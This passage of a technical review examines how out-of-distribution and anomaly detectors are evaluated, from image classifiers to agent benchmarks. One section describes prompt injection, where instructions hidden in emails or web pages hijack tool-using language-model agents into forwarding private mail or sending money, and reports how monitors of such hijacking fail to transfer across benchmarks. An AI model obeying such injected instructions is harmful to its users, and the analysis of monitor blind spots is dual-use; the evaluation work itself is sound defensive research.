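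On near outliers, the AUROC of most detectors was more than 10 points lower in the full-spectrum test than in the ordinary one. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent on near outliers and from 85.2 to 72.3 percent on far ones. MOS, a method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop on near outliers, from 72.9 to 66.2 percent. On these outliers, it therefore scored lower than maximum softmax probability in the ordinary test but higher in the full-spectrum one.

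Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of change directly, using sketches of known classes and photographs of unknown ones. All nine detectors had AUROCs below 50 percent, meaning that each gave the sketch the higher novelty score more often than not. Maximum softmax probability scored 46.4 percent and nearest neighbours 26.3 percent. Several detectors also separated blurred images from ordinary ones even when their networks had random weights and so had learned nothing that could make an image familiar.

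Zhang and colleagues argue that people wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown, and that flagging it discards an answer that may be right. The second point is weaker when the classifier often misclassifies altered images. Its accuracy fell from 76.2 percent to 54.4 percent on the enlarged in-distribution set, so it misclassified nearly half of the images the detector was supposed to accept. The test would count an alarm on any of those misclassified images as a mistake.

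### Scoring the detector and the classifier together

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that most papers on outlier detection give catching a classifier's failures as their goal but then test something else. They add that whether an altered image comes "from another distribution" is a matter of opinion, since nobody has defined how much blur makes a photograph an outlier.

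Another problem with measuring AUROC against errors is that the errors depend on the classifier. Suppose a better classifier gets the ten difficult blurred images right and detector A's scores stay the same. The horses are now the only errors, and A's AUROC against errors falls from 81 to 62.5 percent, even though the system makes fewer mistakes. Conversely, a detection method that interferes with training can cause additional errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC.

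Jaeger and colleagues therefore propose scoring the classifier and detector as one system. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those it accepts:

risk = accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong / all accepted inputs.

Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, with a good detector, risk. In the invented example, the risk at 50 percent coverage is 0 with detector A and 12.5 percent with detector B, if B chooses at random among tied images. At 80 percent coverage, A has accepted all the horses and its risk rises to 25 percent, while B's stays at 12.5 percent. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

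Their experiments covered ordinary test images, 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, new varieties of known classes, and unknown classes. The new varieties included medical images from other clinical sites and animal breeds absent from training. In the tests with unknown classes, they counted every outlier as an error and left out images of known classes that the classifier got wrong, so that a detector's scores on those images would not affect its result.

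The table gives AURC for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100. For the second row, the classifier learned groups of related classes with one class missing from each group, and the test images came from the missing classes.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
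| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Unknown classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers from SVHN | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Across all the study's datasets, maximum softmax probability, alone or averaged over several copies of the network with random units dropped, was the best or nearly the best method on everything except unknown classes. Methods designed for outlier detection did best mainly on far outliers, though the SVHN row is an exception. The large figures in the last three rows partly reflect the mix of images, because AURC, like precision, depends on how common outliers are. SVHN's house numbers outnumber the familiar test images by almost three to one, and a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 gets every house number wrong.

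Joint scoring also reversed the order of two methods on CIFAR-10. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, ranked its classifier's errors better than averaged softmax did. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, so averaged softmax had the lower AURC, 0.52 percent against 0.53. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, at 6.7 percent against 7.3.

The softmax baseline may have looked worse in earlier comparisons because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a very confident network's top probability can round to exactly 1, so its most confident answers can no longer be ranked. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this affected 82 percent of test images and lowered the AUROC against errors from 94.9 to 85.9 percent. Using 64-bit numbers almost eliminated the problem.

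### A correction to the risk-coverage area

Three of the four people who proposed AURC as the main measure later helped replace it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) found that AURC gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence.

When ten predictions, one of them wrong, are ranked from most to least confident, the average risk over the ten levels of coverage depends on where the error ranks. If it ranks first, the risk is 1 when the system accepts one input, 1/2 when it accepts two, and so on, for an average of 29.3 percent. Moving the error from first to second place lowers the average to 19.3 percent, while moving it from ninth to tenth, also a one-place improvement, lowers the average only from 2.1 to 1 percent.

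Their replacement divides the accepted errors by all inputs, including the rejected ones. For the same ten predictions, the average is 10 percent with the error in first place, 9 in second, 2 in ninth and 1 in tenth, so every step counts equally. They call the resulting area AUGRC, for generalized risk. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC is measured against errors,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

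With detector A, AUGRC improves from 8.5 percent with the original dog-and-cat classifier to 8.0 percent with the better one, even though AUROC falls.

On CIFAR-10, AURC scored one system above another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors. The cause was a handful of confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six ordinary test sets.

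Traub and colleagues were comparing the measures and didn't set out to test whether maximum softmax probability keeps its lead. Yang and colleagues separately support that result because they used AUROC against errors, which doesn't overweight the most confident errors. Maximum softmax probability ranked first of nine detectors in all five of their comparisons.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

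Jaeger and colleagues think the tests use the wrong label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept novelty as the target and argue that detectors built on classifiers are unsuited to it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Outlier detection asks whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data.
2. A classifier has a reason to learn only those features that help it tell its own classes apart.
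3. A detector that measures distance between features asks whether an input's features are unusual, and an outlier's may not be.
4. A detector that uses the logits asks whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Familiar images can be ambiguous, and the classifier can be sure about an outlier.

They conclude that these detectors will make some errors however the score is designed. As evidence for the second and third premises, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 53.7 percent.

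They also trained a linear classifier on examples of both ImageNet images and known outliers to separate the two by their features. It still could not fully separate the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might use information that a linear one misses. The experiment is still good evidence that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap in many networks' features.

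The test of the fourth premise compared ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes with images from ImageNet-OOD. Detectors based on logits had AUROCs of only about 60 percent. An alarm on a photograph of both a dog and a cat is false if alarms are scored against novelty, but it could be useful if they are scored against error, because the classifier may well name the animal that the test counts as wrong. The low AUROCs therefore count against the detectors only if the goal is to detect novelty.

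Confident answers about outliers are a problem whether an alarm is scored against novelty or against error. Across 14 networks, logit-based detectors set to accept 95 percent of ImageNet images also accepted more than 60 percent of outliers on average.

Outlier exposure, one proposed remedy, trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of sample outliers. In Li and colleagues' tests, it improved detection of most unknown classes but lowered the classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10 percent. Scoring the method only by its AUROC for unknown classes would hide this drop in accuracy.

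### Errors that a better model could avoid

Paplhám and colleagues distinguish errors that a better model could avoid from those that no model could. Suppose six out of ten people label a blurred photograph a dog and four label it a cat. The best answer, "dog", still differs from 40 percent of the labels. The answer "cat" differs from 60 percent, and the extra 20 percentage points are its regret. An alarm meant to detect regret should flag "cat" but not "dog", although both answers have a high risk of error.

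They ranked 14 methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 test images that each had about 50 human labels. The ranking by regret correlated at 0.18 with the ranking by detection of near outliers and at 0.04 with the ranking by detection of far outliers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It correlated at 0.96 with the ranking by risk and coverage. Chance differences in training don't explain the disagreement with outlier detection, since the regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93.

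Fourteen methods is a small sample for estimating a correlation, and the result varied by task. The correlations between regret and outlier detection were 0.64 and 0.47 when the task was judging age from photographs of faces. The close match between regret and risk also weakened, to a correlation of 0.25, on one set of tree photographs when the networks learned from the full spread of human labels, which left them with mostly unavoidable errors. Measuring regret requires many labels per image, which few datasets have.

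### The case for a novelty label

A classifier trained only on dogs and cats has no correct answer for a horse. Any network therefore misclassifies every image from an unknown class, and Jaeger and colleagues count these images as errors by definition. If the familiar images in a test are all clear and correctly classified, scoring alarms against "unknown class" gives the same result as scoring them against "the model errs".

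An unknown-class label also stays the same when the classifier changes. Researchers can check a set of images once and use it with any network trained on the same classes, as Yang and colleagues did with 13 networks. With an error label, each network has its own set of positives, so a difference in AUROC may come from the detector or from the classifier. Some users also want to find new classes, for example to collect training images of them, and a misclassified image from a known class doesn't help with that.

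It isn't always clear, however, whether a class is unknown. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. It may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so it is debatable whether a cat is an unknown class or a new variety of a known one. They used WordNet, the concept hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes, to keep such cases out of their dataset. The argument also doesn't settle how to treat blurred dogs, the inputs on which the labels disagree.

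A system that must catch both unfamiliar horses and misclassified dogs may do better with two scores. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best rejection rule must balance detecting misclassifications against separating outliers from familiar inputs, and improves two existing detectors by combining their scores. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) trains a classifier with an additional outlier class. It uses the probability of that class to detect outliers, the highest probability among the known classes to detect misclassifications, and a combination of the two to detect either. Researchers can then test each score against its own label, and an operator can respond to each kind of alarm differently, by requesting a sharper photograph of the dog or a new class label for the horse.

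## Testing detectors for agents that act over many steps

An agent, such as a robot or a program that uses software tools, partly determines its own inputs, whereas the photographs sent to an image classifier don't depend on its earlier answers. A robot that misreads an unfamiliar scene may turn the wrong way and end up somewhere it has never been, so one unfamiliar input can lead to many more.

Neighbouring steps in an episode (one complete run at a task) tend to be alike, so 500 steps from one episode contain much less information than 500 unrelated photographs. Novelty can begin partway through an episode, so a test has to record when it begins. The alarm must also come while somebody can still act on it. A detector that flags a failing engine after the crash has classified the episode correctly, but too late for anyone to prevent the crash.

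### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of ordinary steps and an episode lasts 200 steps. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the detector could flag only about one ordinary step in 3,900.

Correlation between steps changes how many episodes contain a false alarm, but the average remains two false alarms per episode.

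| How the scores behave | Episodes with a false alarm | Average number of false alarms in those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at every step | 87% | 2.3 |
| Identical within blocks of 20 steps | 9.6% | 21 |
| Identical throughout an episode | 1% | 200 |

Correlation between steps doesn't always reduce the share of episodes with a false alarm. Suppose a robot's episodes each last 200 steps, and the two steps around touchdown always score above the threshold while no others do. The detector flags only 1 percent of ordinary steps, but every episode has a false alarm. A false-positive rate of 1 percent per step can therefore mean false alarms in anywhere from 1 to 100 percent of episodes.

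An operator can limit false alarms per episode by applying the conformal rule to the highest score from each of a set of ordinary calibration episodes. The steps within an episode can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the calibration episodes and later ordinary episodes come from the same source. But each episode counts as only one example. With 30 calibration episodes, the lowest false-alarm rate the rule can guarantee is 1 in 31 episodes, or 3.2 percent, even if those 30 episodes contain thousands of steps.

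*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) monitors robots controlled by networks that turn images and instructions into movements. Its threshold changes over the episode, so a stage of the task that normally scores high needn't trigger an alarm. The false-alarm guarantee again assumes that calibration and test episodes are interchangeable, which may not hold for a new task. Scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and unseen tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't extend the guarantee to other tasks.

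Some agents run indefinitely, so their detectors have no complete episode to calibrate on. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes several ways to limit false alarms in a continuing stream. One requires a minimum average run length, the mean number of steps before the first false alarm. Others limit the chance of a false alarm within a fixed number of steps or over the whole stream.

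*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) points out that an average run length can hide frequent early alarms. If half of all runs have a false alarm at the first step and the other half at step 20,000, the average is about 10,000 steps. Limiting false alarms over a fixed number of steps avoids this problem, but the threshold then depends on that number, as *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) shows for one common method. A threshold chosen for 200 steps may give far too many false alarms over 2,000.

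### Measuring detection delay

Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the novelty to the first alarm after it. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, shows how this works. It adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k).

Here e_t is a measurement such as the error in predicting the next input, ν is its average under normal conditions, and k is a small allowance for random variation. Suppose ν is 0, k is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5. If a fault raises e_t to 1 and keeps it there, the sum grows by 0.5 a step and reaches the threshold after ten steps. A single odd reading of 4 raises the sum only to 3.5, and the sum returns to zero over the next seven steps if the readings are 0. Halving the threshold would halve the delay for the lasting fault, but the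 single odd reading would then trigger a false alarm.

Some episodes have a false alarm before the novelty starts. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) uses a standard measure that averages the delay only over runs with no earlier alarm. For the detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate and independent steps, only 13 percent of runs would remain in that average if the change came after step 200. The average delay could therefore be short even though false alarms had already interrupted most runs.

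In other episodes, the detector never raises an alarm. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) monitors text for watermarks over 700 steps and counts a miss as a delay of 701. Capping the delay keeps misses in the average but makes the average depend on how long monitoring lasts. If a detector catches half of all faults immediately and misses the rest, its average delay is 167 steps when monitoring continues for 334 steps after each fault, and 500 when it continues for 1,000.

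The share of faults caught before a deadline is often a more useful measure than average delay. Suppose an operator needs an alarm within 20 steps. A detector that always raises its alarm after 50 steps never meets that deadline, yet it can have a much better average delay than a detector that meets it half the time and is very late otherwise.

### Faults injected into a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, released in July 2026, measures both score ranking and detection delay. It reports results for one environment, LunarLander-v3, where an agent lands a simulated craft by firing one of three engines, or none, at each step. The agent also receives eight numbers at each step describing the craft's position, speed, tilt, rotation and contact with the ground.

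One trained agent flew every episode, each limited to 500 steps. Eight detectors learned from 30 normal episodes and then scored 20 episodes for each of nine faults, which always started at step 166. The benchmark applied five of the faults by editing a recording of a normal flight. It applied the other four during the flight, so the agent's later actions responded to them. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector for each fault.

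| Fault | What changes | Where applied | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | Recording | 99.9% |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Recording | 99.8% |
| Broken correlation | Some readings trade places in time | Recording | 99.9% |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | Recording | 99.7% |
| Observation delay | Readings come from up to ten steps earlier | Recording | 69.7% |
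| Stuck actuator | The craft repeats one engine action | Live flight | 91.9% |
| Scaled dynamics | Every change in the craft's state is too large | Live flight | 92.7% |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Changes are too large only when the main engine fires | Live flight | 63.6% |
| Gradual drift | Changes become too large over 200 steps | Live flight | 86.9% |

A craft near the ground produces different readings from one high above it, even when nothing is wrong. The simplest way to score a detector, comparing steps before and after step 166, can therefore reward it for picking up normal changes during a flight. The benchmark checked for this by labelling everything after step 166 in ordinary flights as anomalous. A detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar flight paths diverge, had an AUROC of 81.2 percent on these flights, although they contained no anomalies.

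The main results therefore compare each score after the fault with the score at the same step of an ordinary flight with the same random seed. This reduced the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 90.1 to 53.9 percent, so nearly all of its apparent accuracy came from differences in how late in the flight the scores were taken. The best detector overall, a transition model, fell only from 93.5 to 87.4 percent. It predicts the next state from the current state and action and uses the prediction error as its score.

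Matching the two flights by time step doesn't match their situations exactly, because they may take different paths after a live fault. The score therefore also reflects the consequences of the fault. The best detector of a stuck actuator was a density estimate, which flags rare states without checking whether the craft followed the agent's command. It probably detected that the craft had reached an unusual position, which can happen only after the fault has begun to affect the flight.

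### When the best ranking gives the slowest alarm

On average across all nine faults, the transition model had the highest AUROC and the lowest FPR95 (37.8 percent), but also the longest delay, 272 of a possible 334 steps. A detector based on rolling statistics, such as the average and spread of recent readings, had almost the same FPR95 (38.4 percent) but an average delay of 49 steps.

The next table shows the faults for which the detector with the highest AUROC was noticeably slower than another one.

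| Fault | Highest AUROC | Delay of that detector | Fastest detector | AUROC of fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation delay | Transition model, 69.7% | 323 steps | Rolling statistics, 73 steps | 53.3% |
| Stuck actuator | Density estimate, 91.9% | 45 steps | Mahalanobis, 32 steps | 88.9% |
| Scaled dynamics | Transition model, 92.7% | 297 steps | Rolling statistics, 27 steps | 89.9% |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Transition model, 63.6% | 334 steps | CUSUM, 146 steps | 47.0% |
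| Gradual drift | Transition model, 86.9% | 326 steps | Rolling statistics, 81 steps | 79.9% |

The delays are measured with thresholds set on ordinary flights, whereas FPR95 uses a new threshold for each fault. The transition model's alarm threshold was the highest score it gave any held-out ordinary step. Most steps with scaled dynamics scored higher than the corresponding ordinary steps, but few exceeded that threshold. With action-conditioned dynamics, the transition model raised no alarms in the 20 episodes.

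The same detector had the best FPR95 and the best AUROC for eight of the nine faults. For the ninth, action-conditioned dynamics, the transition model had the highest AUROC, rolling statistics had the lowest FPR95 (76.4 percent, with an AUROC of 48.9), and CUSUM had the shortest detection delay, but none of the three detected the fault well.

The delay comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the other detectors set their threshold at a high percentile of ordinary scores, which allows more false alarms than setting it at the maximum. The delay tables don't show how often each detector raised an alarm on ordinary flights. This matters because a detector that flagged 1 percent of steps at random would have an average delay of about 96 steps, shorter than that of seven of the eight detectors and also shorter than that of CUSUM on action-conditioned dynamics. CUSUM's AUROC there was below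 50 percent, so its short delay is weak evidence that it detected the fault.

A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate per ordinary episode before measuring delay. This might show that the transition model is fast as well as accurate, or that its advantage in AUROC comes mostly from thresholds too low to use.

### Whether the injected faults are toy shifts

A regime switch changes all the readings at once without simulating a flight that could have produced them, so it isn't surprising that a density estimate separates them from normal readings almost perfectly. In the observation-delay test, the agent flew with up-to-date readings, and the benchmark delayed them only in the recording. A real delay would make the agent steer by old information, which could make the problem easier to detect or cause a crash before the detector responded.

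The size of a fault also largely determines how hard it is to detect. *OOD-RL-Bench* tested the transition model on scaled dynamics at several severities:

| Each change in the craft's state, compared with normal | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times as large | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| 1.3 times | 71.4% | 56.4% |
| 1.6 times | 82.6% | 39.7% |
| 1.9 times | 88.2% | 28.7% |
| 2.2 times | 92.7% | 17.0% |

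The headline AUROC of 92.7 percent is for a craft whose state changes more than twice as much per step as it should. Worn parts or a slightly heavier load might be closer to the first row, where the detector was only moderately better than chance. We can't tell from the simulation which row is most realistic, because that depends on the machine.

Injected faults still have advantages that recordings of real failures often lack. Researchers know exactly when the fault starts, so they can measure detection delay, and they have an ordinary flight for comparison. They can also change the severity while keeping everything else fixed. Injected faults help show what a detector is insensitive to, but an average over these nine doesn't estimate performance in use, because they weren't chosen in proportion to how often they occur. The nine faults also leave out new obstacles, new goals and unfamiliar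 equipment. *OOD-RL-Bench* presents the lander results as a demonstration and lists the single environment and single agent among its limitations.

### Detectors of hijacked language-model agents

Agents built on language models call tools such as mail programs and payment services. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's request. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that look for such hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls.

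Hijacking differs from novelty. An agent that uses a new payment tool correctly is doing something unfamiliar but harmless, while a hijacked agent may forward a private email with the mail tool it uses every day. Most of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested also learned from examples of attacks, which a pure novelty detector wouldn't have. The study is still relevant because novelty detectors for agents would also face rare events, long records of actions and tools absent from training.

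The October 2026 paper first audits eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of their mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Six included no test on a second benchmark or data source.

Abbasi and colleagues ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. One detector combined counts of each tool's use with ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of calls and the variety of tools. Its AUROC was 87.9 percent. With a threshold that caught 80 percent of attacks in the training data, it caught 77.1 percent of test attacks and flagged 19.2 percent of harmless sessions. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alerts for every real one.

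That precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary sessions and 38.7 percent of harmless sessions meant to be hard to distinguish from attacks. At the same 2 percent attack rate, precision would be 11.7 percent if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 percent if all were the harder kind. A novelty detector could have the same problem if harmless work in deployment is more varied than the ordinary episodes in its test.

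### When the tools are new

Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools at test time to see how the detectors would handle tools that weren't in the training data. The sequence network in the table takes tool calls in order as input, along with the ten measures of behaviour.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
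| Behaviour only | 83.0% | 83.0% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 87.9% | 78.7% | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence network | 93.6% | 67.4% | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detectors' ranking reversed completely. The crossover came when known tools made up between 48.3 and 77.5 percent of tool calls. A company that replaced about half of its agents' tools could therefore find that the benchmark's best detector was no longer the best for its own sessions.

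The sequence network did badly because it represented every unknown tool with a special symbol that never appeared in training, so it had not learned how to treat it. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with this symbol during training largely fixed the problem. AUROC was then 94.3 percent when the tools were known and 79.4 percent when none were, and the false alarm rate stayed between 5 and 7 percent.

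This fix doesn't make thresholds reliable in general. Another detector converted the text of each step into numbers with a pretrained language model, so an unfamiliar tool name was not an untrained input. Its false-positive rate still rose from 0.1 percent to as much as 10.6 percent in areas of work left out of training. In banking, the threshold was instead too lenient, and the detector caught only 34.5 percent of attacks.

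AUROC changed little when the tasks were new but the tools stayed the same. A benchmark that holds out whole tasks could therefore still miss the change that lowered AUROC most here.

### Moving to a second benchmark

The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 47 to 52 percent. AgentDojo contains recordings of real language models using tools in simulated workplaces. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on other tasks from it, AUROCs ranged from 74 to nearly 100 percent, so AgentDojo was not too hard for these designs.

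A detector based only on words and word pairs had an AUROC of 99.9 percent within AgentDrift and 99.6 percent within AgentDojo, but 52.0 percent when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appeared in 74 percent of ordinary sessions but only 5 percent of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases were enough to identify almost every successful attack. High scores within a benchmark could therefore come from quirks of how it was made, as with image detectors that learned to recognise a dataset.

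The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a compromised session, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions, and one language model produced 81 percent of the compromised ones. Weighting the models more evenly did not improve how well the detector that used behaviour and tool counts transferred.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did much better. It has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions and judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 93.0 percent. AlignmentCheck had not been trained on either benchmark, but Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so this result may be too high.

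Most of the monitor's alerts would still be false if attacks were rare. It flagged 90.0 percent of compromised sessions and 17.3 percent of harmless ones, so its precision would be 9.6 percent at a 2 percent attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Llama, precision was 32.0 percent on AgentDojo but 5.4 percent on AgentDrift. A good result on one benchmark therefore did not guarantee that the monitor's decision rule would work on another.

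AlignmentCheck flags a session if it flags any single step, so errors accumulating across steps probably contribute to these false alerts. If a false-positive rate of 17.3 percent came from five-step sessions with independent errors, the false-positive rate per step would be only 3.7 percent. At that rate, AlignmentCheck would wrongly flag 53 percent of benign 20-step sessions.

Abbasi and colleagues scored finished sessions, so their results don't show whether an alarm would have come before the agent sent the money or the email. This method is appropriate for auditing past sessions, but testing a detector meant to stop attacks would also require measuring how long it takes to raise an alarm.

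### Deciding when to ask an expert

In another kind of test, the alarm can change who acts next. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can hand control to an expert in unfamiliar environments and take it back after the expert has helped (YRC stands for "yield and request control"). The agent, called the novice, has mastered its training tasks but has never worked with the expert.

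The tests use grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. For example, a novice trained in small mazes may have to cross larger ones. The experts are also programs, which makes it practical to run thousands of episodes.

The novice needs a threshold for asking, but during development it has no access to the test tasks or the expert. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, an earlier version of the paper, describe a way to simulate both:

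1. Train a weaker copy of the novice on only a few of the training tasks.
2. Let the weak copy play the part of the novice, and let the real novice play the expert.
3. Run them together on the full set of training tasks.
4. Try thresholds at every tenth percentile of the weak copy's confidence scores, and keep the one that earns the highest average reward.

This avoids tuning directly on the test tasks but still uses some information about them, because the researchers used the novice's score on those tasks to decide how weak the copy should be. They also left out environments where they couldn't make the copy similar enough, and noted that the method did poorly in many of those. The results therefore come from environments where the simulation was relatively faithful, and an operator might not know whether it would be as faithful in a new one.

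The benchmark measures reward minus a penalty for help, not AUROC. The penalty for each step under the expert's control is α times the expert's average reward per step, where α ranges from 0 to 1. *Problem setting*, the documentation for the duo-ai software package, which implements the problem, also allows a penalty for each change of control.

Suppose an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. A novice earns 4 points alone, or 9 if the expert takes over for 20 well-chosen steps. Each expert step deducts α times the expert's average, so the novice's score with help is 9 − 2α. Handing over the whole task gives 10 − 10α. At α = 0.5, the scores are 4 for working alone, 8 for asking selectively and 5 for always asking. Since the right penalty for help varies between users, the benchmark measures the area under the curve of reward against α from 0 to 1. Here the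 areas are also 4, 8 and 5.

This kind of score doesn't require deciding whether an input is truly novel. Asking the expert for help on an unfamiliar step that the novice would have handled well incurs a penalty and brings little benefit. Asking too late also brings little benefit, because the expert can no longer repair the damage.

No method was consistently best in these tests. Asking for help at random, with only the probability of asking tuned, was often competitive with methods that used the novice's confidence or a novelty detector. A detector can have an AUROC above 50 percent and still be no better than random requests at improving the outcome. The timing of requests may matter little if the expert would improve most steps by a similar amount, or the scores may have failed to identify the steps where help mattered.

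To find the main weakness, Danesh and colleagues chose the methods' settings using the real test conditions, but this helped little in most environments. They also let a neural network learn when to ask by practising on the test tasks with the expert, which helped substantially in about half of the environments. That wouldn't be possible in deployment, but it suggests that better thresholds alone would not have solved the problem. The comparison included only one dedicated novelty detector, Deep SVDD, so it is weak evidence of how others would perform.

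### Elements of a realistic test

These studies support a test that measures the whole chain from an unfamiliar situation to a useful response:

1. Collect complete ordinary episodes, including some with harmless changes such as new tools. Use separate episodes for calibration and testing.
2. Give every detector the same limit on false alarms per episode, and keep its threshold fixed for every kind of novelty. A guarantee of at most one false alarm in 100 ordinary episodes requires at least 99 calibration episodes.
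3. Introduce novelty at different times and severities while the agent is running. Keep some kinds of novelty, and a second environment or benchmark, out of the detector's development.
4. Compare scores with those from ordinary episodes at the same time step, to check that the detector isn't just responding to the passage of time.
5. Report the share of cases caught before a stated deadline, along with the share of ordinary episodes interrupted and the precision at several plausible base rates.
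6. Let the alarm trigger the planned response, such as stopping or asking an expert. Compare the final outcome, including the cost of help, with that of an agent that asks equally often at random.

Collecting enough ordinary episodes may be the hardest requirement to meet. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per episode to within half a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1,500 independent test episodes. A simulator can produce that many easily, but a physical robot that needs ten minutes per episode would have to run for about 250 hours.
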